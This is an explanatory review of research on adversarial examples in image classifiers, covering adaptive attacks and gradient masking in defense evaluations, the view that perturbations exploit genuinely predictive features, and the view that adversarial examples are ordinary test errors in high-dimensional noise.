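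Kerckhoffs' principle is a good design assumption for anyone whose model may leak, but it is not evidence of what attackers can actually do. A service that cuts off suspicious users after a few queries may run safely for years on a model that would fail a white-box test.

The principle also doesn't apply to attackers who cannot make the required change. The guide itself notes that malware authors may struggle to control the features that a detector measures. Other attackers have an easier method, so repairing the model's weakness to small perturbations would not stop them, even though the weakness is real. "Almost certainly" is therefore too strong as a general statement about real attackers, though it fits a case like the ad blocker, where the attacker has both the model and a motive.

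### Trying to break one's own defense

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy by attacking the model, so a badly run attack makes a weak model look strong. This happens easily because a defense can obstruct the search for adversarial examples without removing any. Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. If a defense rounds off colour values before classifying an image, tiny changes to the input usually do not change the output, so the gradient is zero and the attack makes no progress, even though the harmful perturbations still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

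Computer security has long dealt with opponents who study a defense before attacking it. Researchers imitate them with adaptive attacks, each designed for one defense with full knowledge of how it works. They have to ask why the usual methods fail and what would succeed instead. Carlini and colleagues thought tests without adaptive attacks had very little value, even for researchers interested in accidents or human ability, because those researchers also need to know the model's greatest weakness. Tramèr and colleagues gave the reason in what they called an informal "no-free-lunch" theorem: for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it and still isn't robust.

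After spending months making a defense work, its inventors are supposed to be the first to do everything they can to defeat it, since only their failure gives anyone a reason to believe in it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

The 2019 guide lists some checks for whether an attack has been run badly. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. A larger ε should never make the attacker less successful. With an ℓ∞ limit of half the full scale, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so any accuracy above random guessing means something is wrong with the test. The guide warns against relying on these checks, since a worthless defense could pass every one, and some of the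 strongest defenses did not pass them all.

They also asked researchers to publish their code and trained models. When Athalye's group re-examined a set of defenses in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing them.

### The record

Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which seven papers had proposed within about a year. Researchers had turned to detection because nobody had managed to classify the altered images correctly. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker accounted for it, every attempt succeeded, with perturbations only 10% larger on average than those needed without a detector. Five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

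The next year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted. The inventors claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, and none came with a mathematical proof. In the slides for his 2019 talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini credited the inventors with a serious effort and noted that evaluation took up about half of most of the papers.

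Seven of the nine defenses nevertheless relied on a form of gradient masking. Six of these fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested without the adversarial training that some of the inventors had added. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The other two defenses were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye's group measured 47% accuracy for Mądry's method on CIFAR-10, close to what Mądry's group had reported.

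According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses whose inventors tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team picked thirteen recent defenses from three top conferences, almost all of which had undergone such tests, and broke every one using existing techniques. The defenses' inventors had often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defense, or had built one so complicated that it hardly worked.

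One of the thirteen defenses combined a network designed to have useless gradients with adversarial training, and its inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr's group reduced this to 0.16%, so the new component had destroyed the protection that adversarial training provides on its own. Another defense had seemed so well tested that Tramèr's group expected it to withstand their attacks, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The inventors of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results.

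In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security, accepted a defense called Sabre, which tries to filter noise out of an image before classifying it. Its inventors claimed to have cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024) noticed in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that the Sabre paper reported about 93% accuracy even when the allowed perturbation was large enough to turn every image into a grey square. For spoken commands, the paper reported higher accuracy under attack than without one, which is impossible in a correct worst-case test because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged.

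Carlini traced the figures to a bug in the test code. Correcting one line reduced Sabre's accuracy under attack to 0%. The inventors responded with three revised versions, and he found a flaw in each. In the 2024 talk, he demonstrated how he broke the last one. The model classified 92% of unmodified images correctly, and its accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested with the inventors' own attack. After Carlini changed a single character, accuracy fell to about 5%.

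Sabre's inventors replied that their filter is stronger on noisier images, which they said explained the higher accuracy under attack. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective existing attack for each image, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. Carlini pointed out that their paper had not said this. He was more worried about the reviewers. If experts cannot tell a defense that stops 90% of attacks from one that stops none on the simplest image datasets, he saw little hope that they could judge defenses in real products.

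None of these studies sampled defenses at random, so they can't establish a failure rate for the whole field. Tramèr's group looked for defenses that illustrated different ideas, and Carlini chose Sabre after seeing that its numbers were impossible. But expert reviewers had accepted most of these papers, so they are unlikely to be the field's weakest work. The 2020 results are the most troubling, because by then almost everyone nominally followed the recommended practice.

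Researchers have also been slow to learn this lesson. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes another defense whose reported robustness depended on gradient masking, which two existing tests would have revealed. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same mistake in research on model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. Researchers had judged new defenses by fixed attacks, and some of the apparent privacy disappeared under attacks adapted to the defenses.

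Good adaptive attacks take skilled work, and Tramèr and colleagues insisted that no automated tool could replace it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested this by giving AI agents the code of published defenses. The best agent broke 18 of 24 defenses written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 that used researchers' original, untidy code. The agents used models available in early 2025.

### What counts as progress

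On this view, a defense is an advance if it makes a precise claim and survives serious attempts by other people to refute it. A high score that only the inventors have measured counts for very little. A convincing break is also an advance, but it has to stay within the limits that the inventors stated. It helps if the attackers send their examples to the inventors for checking, as Tramèr's group offered to do.

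Surviving this test is a low bar by the standards of other security fields. In his slides, Carlini borrowed a comparison from David Evans. Cryptographers may design a cipher so that an attack has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success, and consider it broken if someone doubles that chance. For computer systems, the target is about 1 in 2³², and a system is considered broken at about 1 in 2²⁰. In machine learning, people call a defense good if attacks succeed half the time and broken if they succeed every time.

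Few defenses have withstood even small perturbations. In its review of earlier work, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names two kinds that withstand adaptive attacks, adversarial training and certified defenses. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs, becomes harder to use as models grow, and does not protect against types of perturbation left out of training. The proofs behind certified defenses usually cover only perturbations even smaller than those people fail to notice.

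Researchers may also have too little reason to work on defenses. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argued that the field rewards people more for finding vulnerabilities than for fixing them. An attack paper can succeed by defeating one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the system slower or less accurate. Even then, a later paper may overturn the result. Defenses can also require expensive engineering that university researchers are badly placed to do, and companies that do it often keep their methods private.

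Zhang supported this by classifying the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research, and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The ratio was 2.1 to 1 in papers from security conferences and journals and 1.12 to 1 in papers from AI venues. Of another 21 surveys, 15 cited both kinds of paper in a way that allowed a comparison, and their average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

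The direction of the imbalance is plausible, but its size depends heavily on which reviews are counted. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, while one of certified robustness cites 19 and 162. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews together cite 1.4 attack papers for every defense paper. That ratio drops to 1.1 without the black-box review and rises to 1.9 without the certified robustness review. Three of Zhang's additional surveys cover adversarial examples and allow a comparison, and their ratios are 0.6, 1.8 and 3.6.

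Zhang's categories are also a problem, because Zhang counted a paper as attack research if it mainly demonstrates or evaluates ways to exploit weaknesses. That would probably include the studies that exposed gradient masking, although they did more than most defense papers to establish which defenses work.

Zhang considered two objections. The first was that researchers may need to map the threats before they can build good defenses. Zhang thought this a weak excuse in the case of adversarial examples, which people had already studied for years. The second was that the field has enough ideas for defenses but lacks the engineering to put them into use. Zhang partly accepted this and widened the proposal to include maintenance, deployment and better ways for companies to share what they learn. The paper does not specify which incentives would bring this about.

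## The view that adversarial examples show what networks learn from data

Mądry's group at MIT tried to explain why adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The drop is surprising at first, because the method amounts to training on extra, harder examples, which usually helps. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially of handwritten digits, but lowered it when they used all the training data. On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network had 92.2% clean accuracy, while the one they trained against perturbations of up to 8/255 had 79.6%. Adding unmodified images to each training batch raised clean accuracy to 84.7% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.9% to 37.6%.

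Their explanation became a claim about adversarial examples in general. On this view, a perturbation fools a network by altering patterns that really predict the label, though people cannot see them or do not use them, so the network's mistake is evidence about the data as well as the network.

### Ten thousand weak clues

Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification task simple enough to solve on paper. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite the rest of the time. The other d features are weak. Each is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 3/√d, each weak feature has a mean of 0.03 when y is +1 and −0.03 when y is −1.

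A single weak feature is almost worthless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Their average is a different matter. Averaging 10,000 independent features reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03 times the label, so the average usually falls well on the correct side of zero:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}]=\Pr\big[\mathcal N(0.03,\,0.01^2)>0\big]=\Phi(3)\approx 99.9\%$$

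where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier that uses only the average therefore does better than one that uses only x₁.

Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, which is tiny compared with a weak feature's natural spread of 1. If all the shifts go against the label, the average, measured in the label's direction, falls from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls from 99.9% to about 0.1%. The same attack only moves x₁ from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change.

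Goodfellow and colleagues had already explained how many small changes can add up in a linear classifier. The toy model explains why the classifier would give weight to many weak features. Each one carries a little information about the label, so a classifier trained for accuracy should use all of them.

It also explains the lost accuracy. Suppose that a classifier is right 99% of the time. Since x₁ is wrong in 5% of cases and the classifier in only 1%, the classifier can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of the cases where x₁ and the weak features disagree. After the attack, the weak features point the wrong way in the 95% of cases where x₁ is right, and their distribution is the same as in a natural disagreement. The classifier therefore still follows x₁ at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

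In general, if x₁ is right with probability p and the classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

when the attacker can shift each feature by 2η or more. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy could have a robust accuracy of up to 76%. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly.

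Tsipras and colleagues also proved that ordinary training produces the fragile solution in this task. When the weak features are slightly stronger, a standard linear method is more than 99% accurate without an attacker but less than 1% accurate with one. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and the resulting classifier is 95% accurate in both conditions.

The researchers acknowledged that they built the trade-off into this task by choosing a distribution for which no classifier is both very accurate and robust. The group later described a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one. Networks trained on photographs could therefore rely on fragile patterns even if classifying photographs does not require a trade-off.

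As a check on real data, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.2. A pixel should help against an attacker only if its correlation with the label is at least about as large as that limit. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training ignored those below a threshold. On the training images, the attack reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 98.4% to 13.7%, and the adversarially trained classifier's from 94.1% to 76.1%. The test figures printed for the adversarially trained classifier cannot both be correct, because they give it a higher accuracy under attack (74.7%) than on unmodified digits (70.1%).

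The most suggestive result was that a classifier trained in the ordinary way, on only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, was more robust than the adversarially trained one. For linear classifiers, at least, removing the weak clues from the data improved robustness as much as changing the training method did.

### What counts as a feature

Pixels are too simple a unit for deep networks, so Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) used a broader definition of a feature in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined it as any function f that takes an input and returns a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature could measure how furry an animal looks, or something for which people have no word.

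For a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the usefulness of a feature is its average agreement with the label:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]$$

Its robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature has positive usefulness but fails to keep any positive agreement with the label under attack. In the toy model, with shifts of up to 0.06, the numbers come out like this:

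| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of all 10,000 weak features, rescaled | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Ilyas and colleagues treated the numbers computed by the last layer before the output as a deep network's features, which a linear classifier then weights and sums. Ordinary training adjusts the network to make its answers match the labels, so all that matters about a feature is its usefulness for predicting them. Nothing in the loss favours ears and tails over an equally predictive pattern that no person would notice.

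In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) pointed out a gap in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can qualify as useful and non-robust even though its fragile part predicts nothing. The MIT group accepted this but replied that their experiments with relabelled images would have failed if networks relied on such mixtures.

### Filtering the training images

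If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, then ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Nobody knows how to list the fragile features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They worked mostly with CIFAR-10 and with ResNet-50, a standard design for image classifiers. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mostly on robust features.
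2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Alter the starting image until the robust network's last-layer features are nearly the same for it as for the original image.
4. Give the altered image the original's label, and train a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way.

The random starting image matters because the procedure only adjusts features that the robust network uses. Any other pattern should stay roughly as it was in the starting image, which has no connection with the new label. Those patterns therefore give a network trained on the resulting images little help in predicting the labels.

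As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They tested all the trained networks on unfiltered test images. The attacks had ℓ2 limits of 0.25 and 0.5, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. A change at the larger limit, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, would shift each colour value by about 2.3 steps out of 255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
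|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered by an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The new network resisted about half of the weaker attacks, although it had never trained on images attacked to fool it. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy levelled off at about 48% when the researchers ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps and tried a second type of attack. The results were the same when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the images were not just a disguised copy of the filter's parameters.

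The network trained on filtered images was still much less robust than the filter. Part of the gap came from ordinary failure to generalize. Under the weaker attack, accuracy was 77.3% on the filtered training images and 62.5% on new images filtered the same way. It dropped further, to 48.3%, on the original, unfiltered test images.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, used this result to argue against blaming adversarial examples on one ingredient of training, such as the ResNet design or the usual optimization method. A network with the same ingredients became partly robust when only the data changed. This is a fair argument against the claim that any of these ingredients always leads to extreme fragility. It does not rule out that they contribute, since the robustness was partial and adversarial training had produced the filter.

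### Learning from wrong labels

The group's other experiment does the opposite, removing the connection between the label and anything a person can see, so that the network has only the perturbations to learn from.

The researchers took an ordinary network and a training image, such as a photograph of a cat. They chose a target class, such as "deer", and searched for a perturbation with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5 that made the network choose that class. They then labeled the perturbed image "deer", though it still looked like a cat to people. After doing this to every training image, they trained a new network on the perturbed images using only the new labels. They tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

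For the random-label set, they drew each target at random from all the classes. For the shifted-label set, they gave every image the label of the next class on the list, so cats were always labeled as deer and dogs as frogs. They repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
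|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on seemingly mislabelled images scored far higher on normal photographs, even though the only consistent and correct link between the training images and their labels was a perturbation too faint to notice.

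Engstrom and colleagues explained the logic by comparing two possible worlds. In the first, networks are oversensitive to patterns that have nothing to do with real cats or deer, perhaps because of quirks in the training sample. A perturbation would then add a meaningless "deer" pattern to the cat. The new network would learn this pattern, but it wouldn't help with real photographs of deer, so the network's accuracy would be close to chance. In the second world, the perturbation adds something that real photographs of deer also contain. Learning it would help on new photographs, as it did in the experiment.

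The random-label result is open to a subtler objection, which the shifted labels address. A robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels have no correlation with this feature at first, but a small perturbation that pushes each image towards its new label could raise or lower the feature by 0.1, creating a weak correlation. The new network could then learn to recognize cats from a visible feature. This probably happens to some extent, since training on random labels still gave 25.2% accuracy when the researchers used a robust network to create the perturbations.

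With shifted labels, the same small push cannot raise test accuracy. In a two-class version of the experiment, a cat labelled "dog" would still have a value of 0.9 for the cat feature. A network that learned from visible content would learn to call cats dogs, and would get nearly every test image wrong. In the ten-class experiment, the network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%, so it had relied more on the faint patterns, which pointed to the true label, than on the visible ones. When a robust network supplied the perturbations, the result reversed, and the trained network gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

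The relabelled images gave the researchers no meaningful validation data, so they could have accidentally tuned their settings to the test set. To check, they tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a set of images that other researchers had collected to imitate the original test set. Accuracy was 55% after training on random labels and 44% after training on shifted ones, so the effect was not limited to the original test set.

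The experiment is strong evidence that standard attacks alter patterns with real predictive value, but weaker evidence of how much an ordinary network depends on those patterns. A network can learn to classify 44% of test images correctly from faint patterns alone when the visible ones mislead it, but faint patterns do not necessarily account for 44 points of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues also did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, though their title suggests it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues agreed that these came from faults in the model. They claimed that fixing such faults would not be enough, because attackers could still exploit the useful features. They did not identify what those features look like, but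 *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that these features respond to small patterns typically entangled with larger ones that people can interpret.

### Why the same attack works on different networks

When Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, some adversarial examples for one network also fooled the other. Accidents in each network's training could not easily explain this. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues suggested that both halves contain the same weak clues because they come from the same source, so any network that learns those clues will be vulnerable to an attack that reverses them.

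Ilyas and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea. If a network design readily learns the fragile features that a ResNet-50 uses, then attacks built on the ResNet-50 should often fool ordinary networks of that design. They trained five designs on the shifted-label images, which they had created with a ResNet-50, and measured each one's accuracy on normal test images. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinary networks of each design. The attacks more often fooled the designs that had learned more from the shifted-label images. The pattern held when they counted an attack as successful only if it produced the wrong label the attacker wanted.

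Five designs are a small sample, and some may resemble ResNet-50 more closely than others in ways that affect both measurements. Nakkiran's examples offer a check, because he built them not to transfer, and networks could not learn from them either. Engstrom and colleagues added his examples to the comparison and found that they fitted the same trend.

Transferred attacks often fail, which is also consistent with the account. If two networks learn overlapping but different sets of fragile features, an attack made for one should work only some of the time on the other, though the account gives no way to predict how often.

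### Two ways of measuring distance

A feature is only fragile relative to some limit on the attacker. To study this relation exactly, Ilyas and colleagues used a model in which each class forms a cloud of points with a normal distribution. The clouds have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance Σ, which describes how far the data spread in each direction. The best classifier computes

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

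This gives the most weight to directions in which the classes are far apart relative to their spread. A tiny difference between the classes in some direction can be very informative if the data hardly vary in that direction.

A made-up example with two measurements shows how this causes trouble. Suppose the first measurement has a mean of 1 or −1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second has a mean of 0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each mean is two standard deviations from zero, so the measurements are equally informative, and a classifier that uses either one alone is right 97.7% of the time. The best classifier uses both and is right 99.8% of the time. It gives the first measurement a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 40.

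An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 0.2 will use almost all of it on the second measurement, where 0.2 is four standard deviations. On the first measurement, it would be less than half of one. The attack lowers the best classifier's accuracy to about 50%, but a classifier that uses only the first measurement still gets 94.5% right.

The classifier in effect measures change in units of the data's own spread, which statisticians call Mahalanobis distance, while the attacker pays for change in ordinary distance. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the damage depends on the mismatch between the two. In a version of the problem where the attacker pays a penalty C for larger perturbations instead of facing a fixed limit, the attack raises the loss of the best ordinary classifier by

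$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2-d$$

where σᵢ² is the variance in direction i, and C is large enough to keep every denominator positive. The terms for low-variance directions dominate the sum. If the total variance is fixed, the sum is smallest when the data spread equally in every direction, so that the two ways of measuring distance agree.

They also worked out what adversarial training does in this model. It learns the same means as ordinary training but acts as if the data varied more than they really do. In a direction with true variance σ², it learns the variance

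$$\sigma_r^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where λ gets smaller as the attacker gets stronger. The term 1/λ is the same in every direction, so it matters most where the true variance is small. In the example with two measurements, training against perturbations that average about 0.2 in size changes the weights from 4 and 40 to about 3 and 1.8. The resulting classifier is right 98.3% of the time without an attack and 95.1% of the time under one. It gives up 1.5 points of clean accuracy because it has mostly stopped using a measurement that was as informative as the other.

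Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the loss gradient of a robust network, displayed as an image, tended to follow the edges of objects, while the gradient of an ordinary network looked like noise. The Gaussian model offers a simple analogue. In the example, the ordinary classifier's weights point 79 degrees away from the line joining the two class means, while the robust classifier's weights point only 25 degrees away. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for the worst-case choice of means.

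Photographs do not form two simple clusters, so the theorems do not establish how robust a real network could become. They do show that a classifier can be vulnerable without having learned anything false, since the best ordinary classifier in this model is vulnerable even though it represents the data distribution exactly.

### Rival explanations

The feature account is one of several competing explanations. Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial inputs form rare pockets that test sets miss. Others blamed overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training sample. Neither idea easily explains the result with the relabelled images, because chance patterns and rare pockets would not have helped a new network classify ordinary test photographs.

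Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linear behaviour of networks. Ilyas and colleagues thought this explained why simple gradient attacks work, but pointed out that less linear classifiers are not more robust. Other theorists have proved that, for certain distributions over many dimensions, every classifier must have errors close to most inputs. Such limits may apply to photographs too, but they cannot be the whole explanation, since adversarial training produces reasonably robust networks on the same images.

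Some rival explanations are easier to combine with the feature account. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued in 2018 that learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning an accurate one. Ilyas and colleagues expected this too, because a robust network has to discard some of the useful information in each image and so needs more images. They also accepted that adversarial errors are closely connected to errors in random noise, but objected that this does not explain why networks fail on noisy images.

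### Fragile by human standards

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon". People decide that two photographs within a certain ℓp distance show the same thing, and expect a network to classify them the same way. The training labels do not encode this expectation. A network that uses the difference between the photographs as evidence may be using the data well but not in the way its developers wanted.

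If this view is right, developers cannot expect vulnerability to disappear as networks become more accurate. They have to specify which patterns a network should ignore, either by filtering the data or by choosing perturbations for adversarial training. This may reduce accuracy, because the ignored patterns are useful evidence. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that people may score below machines on some image collections because people naturally ignore some of the brittle patterns that machines use.

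The view also implies that making an explanation of a network's decision easier to understand can make it less accurate. Many methods smooth or simplify an explanation until it highlights recognizable parts of the image, which leaves out any patterns the network used that people cannot recognize. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argued that an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network unless the network is trained to use features that people understand.

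Progress in this research means finding out which signals networks use, where they come from and how training can change them. An experiment such as the one with shifted labels can be an advance even though it produces no defense. Higher robust accuracy is useful mainly as a sign that a network has stopped relying on some class of patterns, which researchers still have to identify. The choice of norm also needs a different justification than in security research. Someone who wants networks to see as people do should choose changes that people ignore, which the ℓp norms only roughly approximate.

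## The view that adversarial examples are ordinary test errors

Image classifiers make mistakes on noisy, blurred and foggy photographs as well as on adversarial ones. In a 2020 talk, *The Robustness Problem*, Gilmer argued that the adversarial mistakes don't need a separate theory. If a classifier makes any errors, one of them must be the closest to a given image, and an adversarial example is "the nearest error". That leaves the question of why the nearest error is so close when the classifier is almost always right. Gilmer and his co-authors had already looked for the answer in the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

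### Errors on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, replaced photographs with a task they could analyse exactly. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. A perfect classifier exists, since it only has to check whether the point is more than 1.15 from the centre.

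They trained a small network on 50 million random points and tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it made no mistakes. They then used projected gradient descent to search for errors, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its correct label did not change. The search found errors, and the nearest one to a random starting point was on average 0.18 away, whereas two random points on the smaller sphere are typically about 1.41 apart.

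Szegedy's guess that adversarial inputs are rare but densely spread is correct for the spheres. Almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to the equator, wherever the poles are placed. Even a cap of errors that covers a tiny fraction of the surface therefore reaches from one pole nearly to the equator, so it is close to almost every other point.

A cap is also the best case. Gilmer's group used an older theorem in geometry to show that any other arrangement of the same quantity of errors would bring them closer to a typical point. If a model has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error can be no more than about

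$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt d}$$

where d is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In 500 dimensions, 99% accuracy allows an average distance of about 0.10. To double that distance, a model would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. The limit applies to every kind of model, and the three networks that the researchers compared, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to it.

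They also trained a simpler network whose workings they could write out. After a rotation of the input, it computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2$$

and answers "outer sphere" if the total is above 1. It is perfect only if every coefficient αᵢ is between 0.59 (which is 1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a fixed set of a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the researchers estimated the error rate at no more than about 1 in 100 billion. They warned that such an estimate may be inaccurate for events this rare. On a random point, the coefficients that are too large and those that are too small cancel out. An attacker can choose a point that lies entirely along one bad direction.

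When the researchers started this network with correct coefficients and continued training, its average loss, the usual measure of performance, fell. But its worst-case loss, which matters to an attacker, rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again.

The theorem depends on the shape of the data, and Gilmer's group found that it does not carry over to handwritten digits, which vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. The researchers described a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of digits but lies an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. Digit classifiers could therefore become much more robust without making fewer mistakes on clean data. Nobody has proved a limit for natural images like the one for spheres.

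Even on the spheres, the data do not make fragility inevitable. Standard networks are very hard to make robust on this task, but *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes how to build a nearly perfect, robust classifier from the distances between points.

### From noise to the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) looked for a similar link in real image classifiers. They added Gaussian noise to images, shifting every colour value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, and measured the classifiers' error rate.

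Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance D from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. However many values the image has, that part is a single random number with standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that this number exceeds D, so

$$\mu=\Phi(-D/\sigma),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

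If σ is 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise is typically much longer than this, because each of the image's n colour values contributes to its length of about σ√n. That is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. So if the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies of the larger image wrong at a distance of about 39, there is an error more than 160 times closer.

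In three dimensions the same noise has a typical length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. Perhaps adversarial examples seem so strange because people's intuitions about distance come from a space where random noise and the worst possible change are about the same size.

### How well real networks fit

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared that level with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Most images fell close to the predicted line. Mądry's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its nearest errors were farther away than the formula predicts.

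The formula fits single images less closely. For one CIFAR-10 image, it predicted an error at a distance of 0.081, and the search found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, it predicted that the label "miniature poodle" would appear at 0.246, and the search found that label at 0.189. When the researchers searched for any wrong label, they found one 0.024 from the same picture. If the boundary there were flat, noise of the strength they used would have produced that label in more than a third of the noisy copies. The search may also have missed closer errors.

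Mądry's digit classifier is a clear exception, because adversarial training made it resist small perturbations without making it any better at reading noisy digits. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

For images that already contain noise, they did not need to assume a flat boundary. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, then at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the boundary has. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which is closely related to the theorem about spheres. When σ is 0.1, raising the median distance from a noisy copy to an error from 0.23 to 0.5 would require an error rate in noise of about 3 in 10 million. The five networks they measured already had median distances close to the maximum possible for their error rates. But the theorem applies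 only to the noisy copies, so the clean image could in principle be far from any error. A similar formula appears in randomized smoothing, a method of proving robustness by averaging a model's answers over noisy copies.

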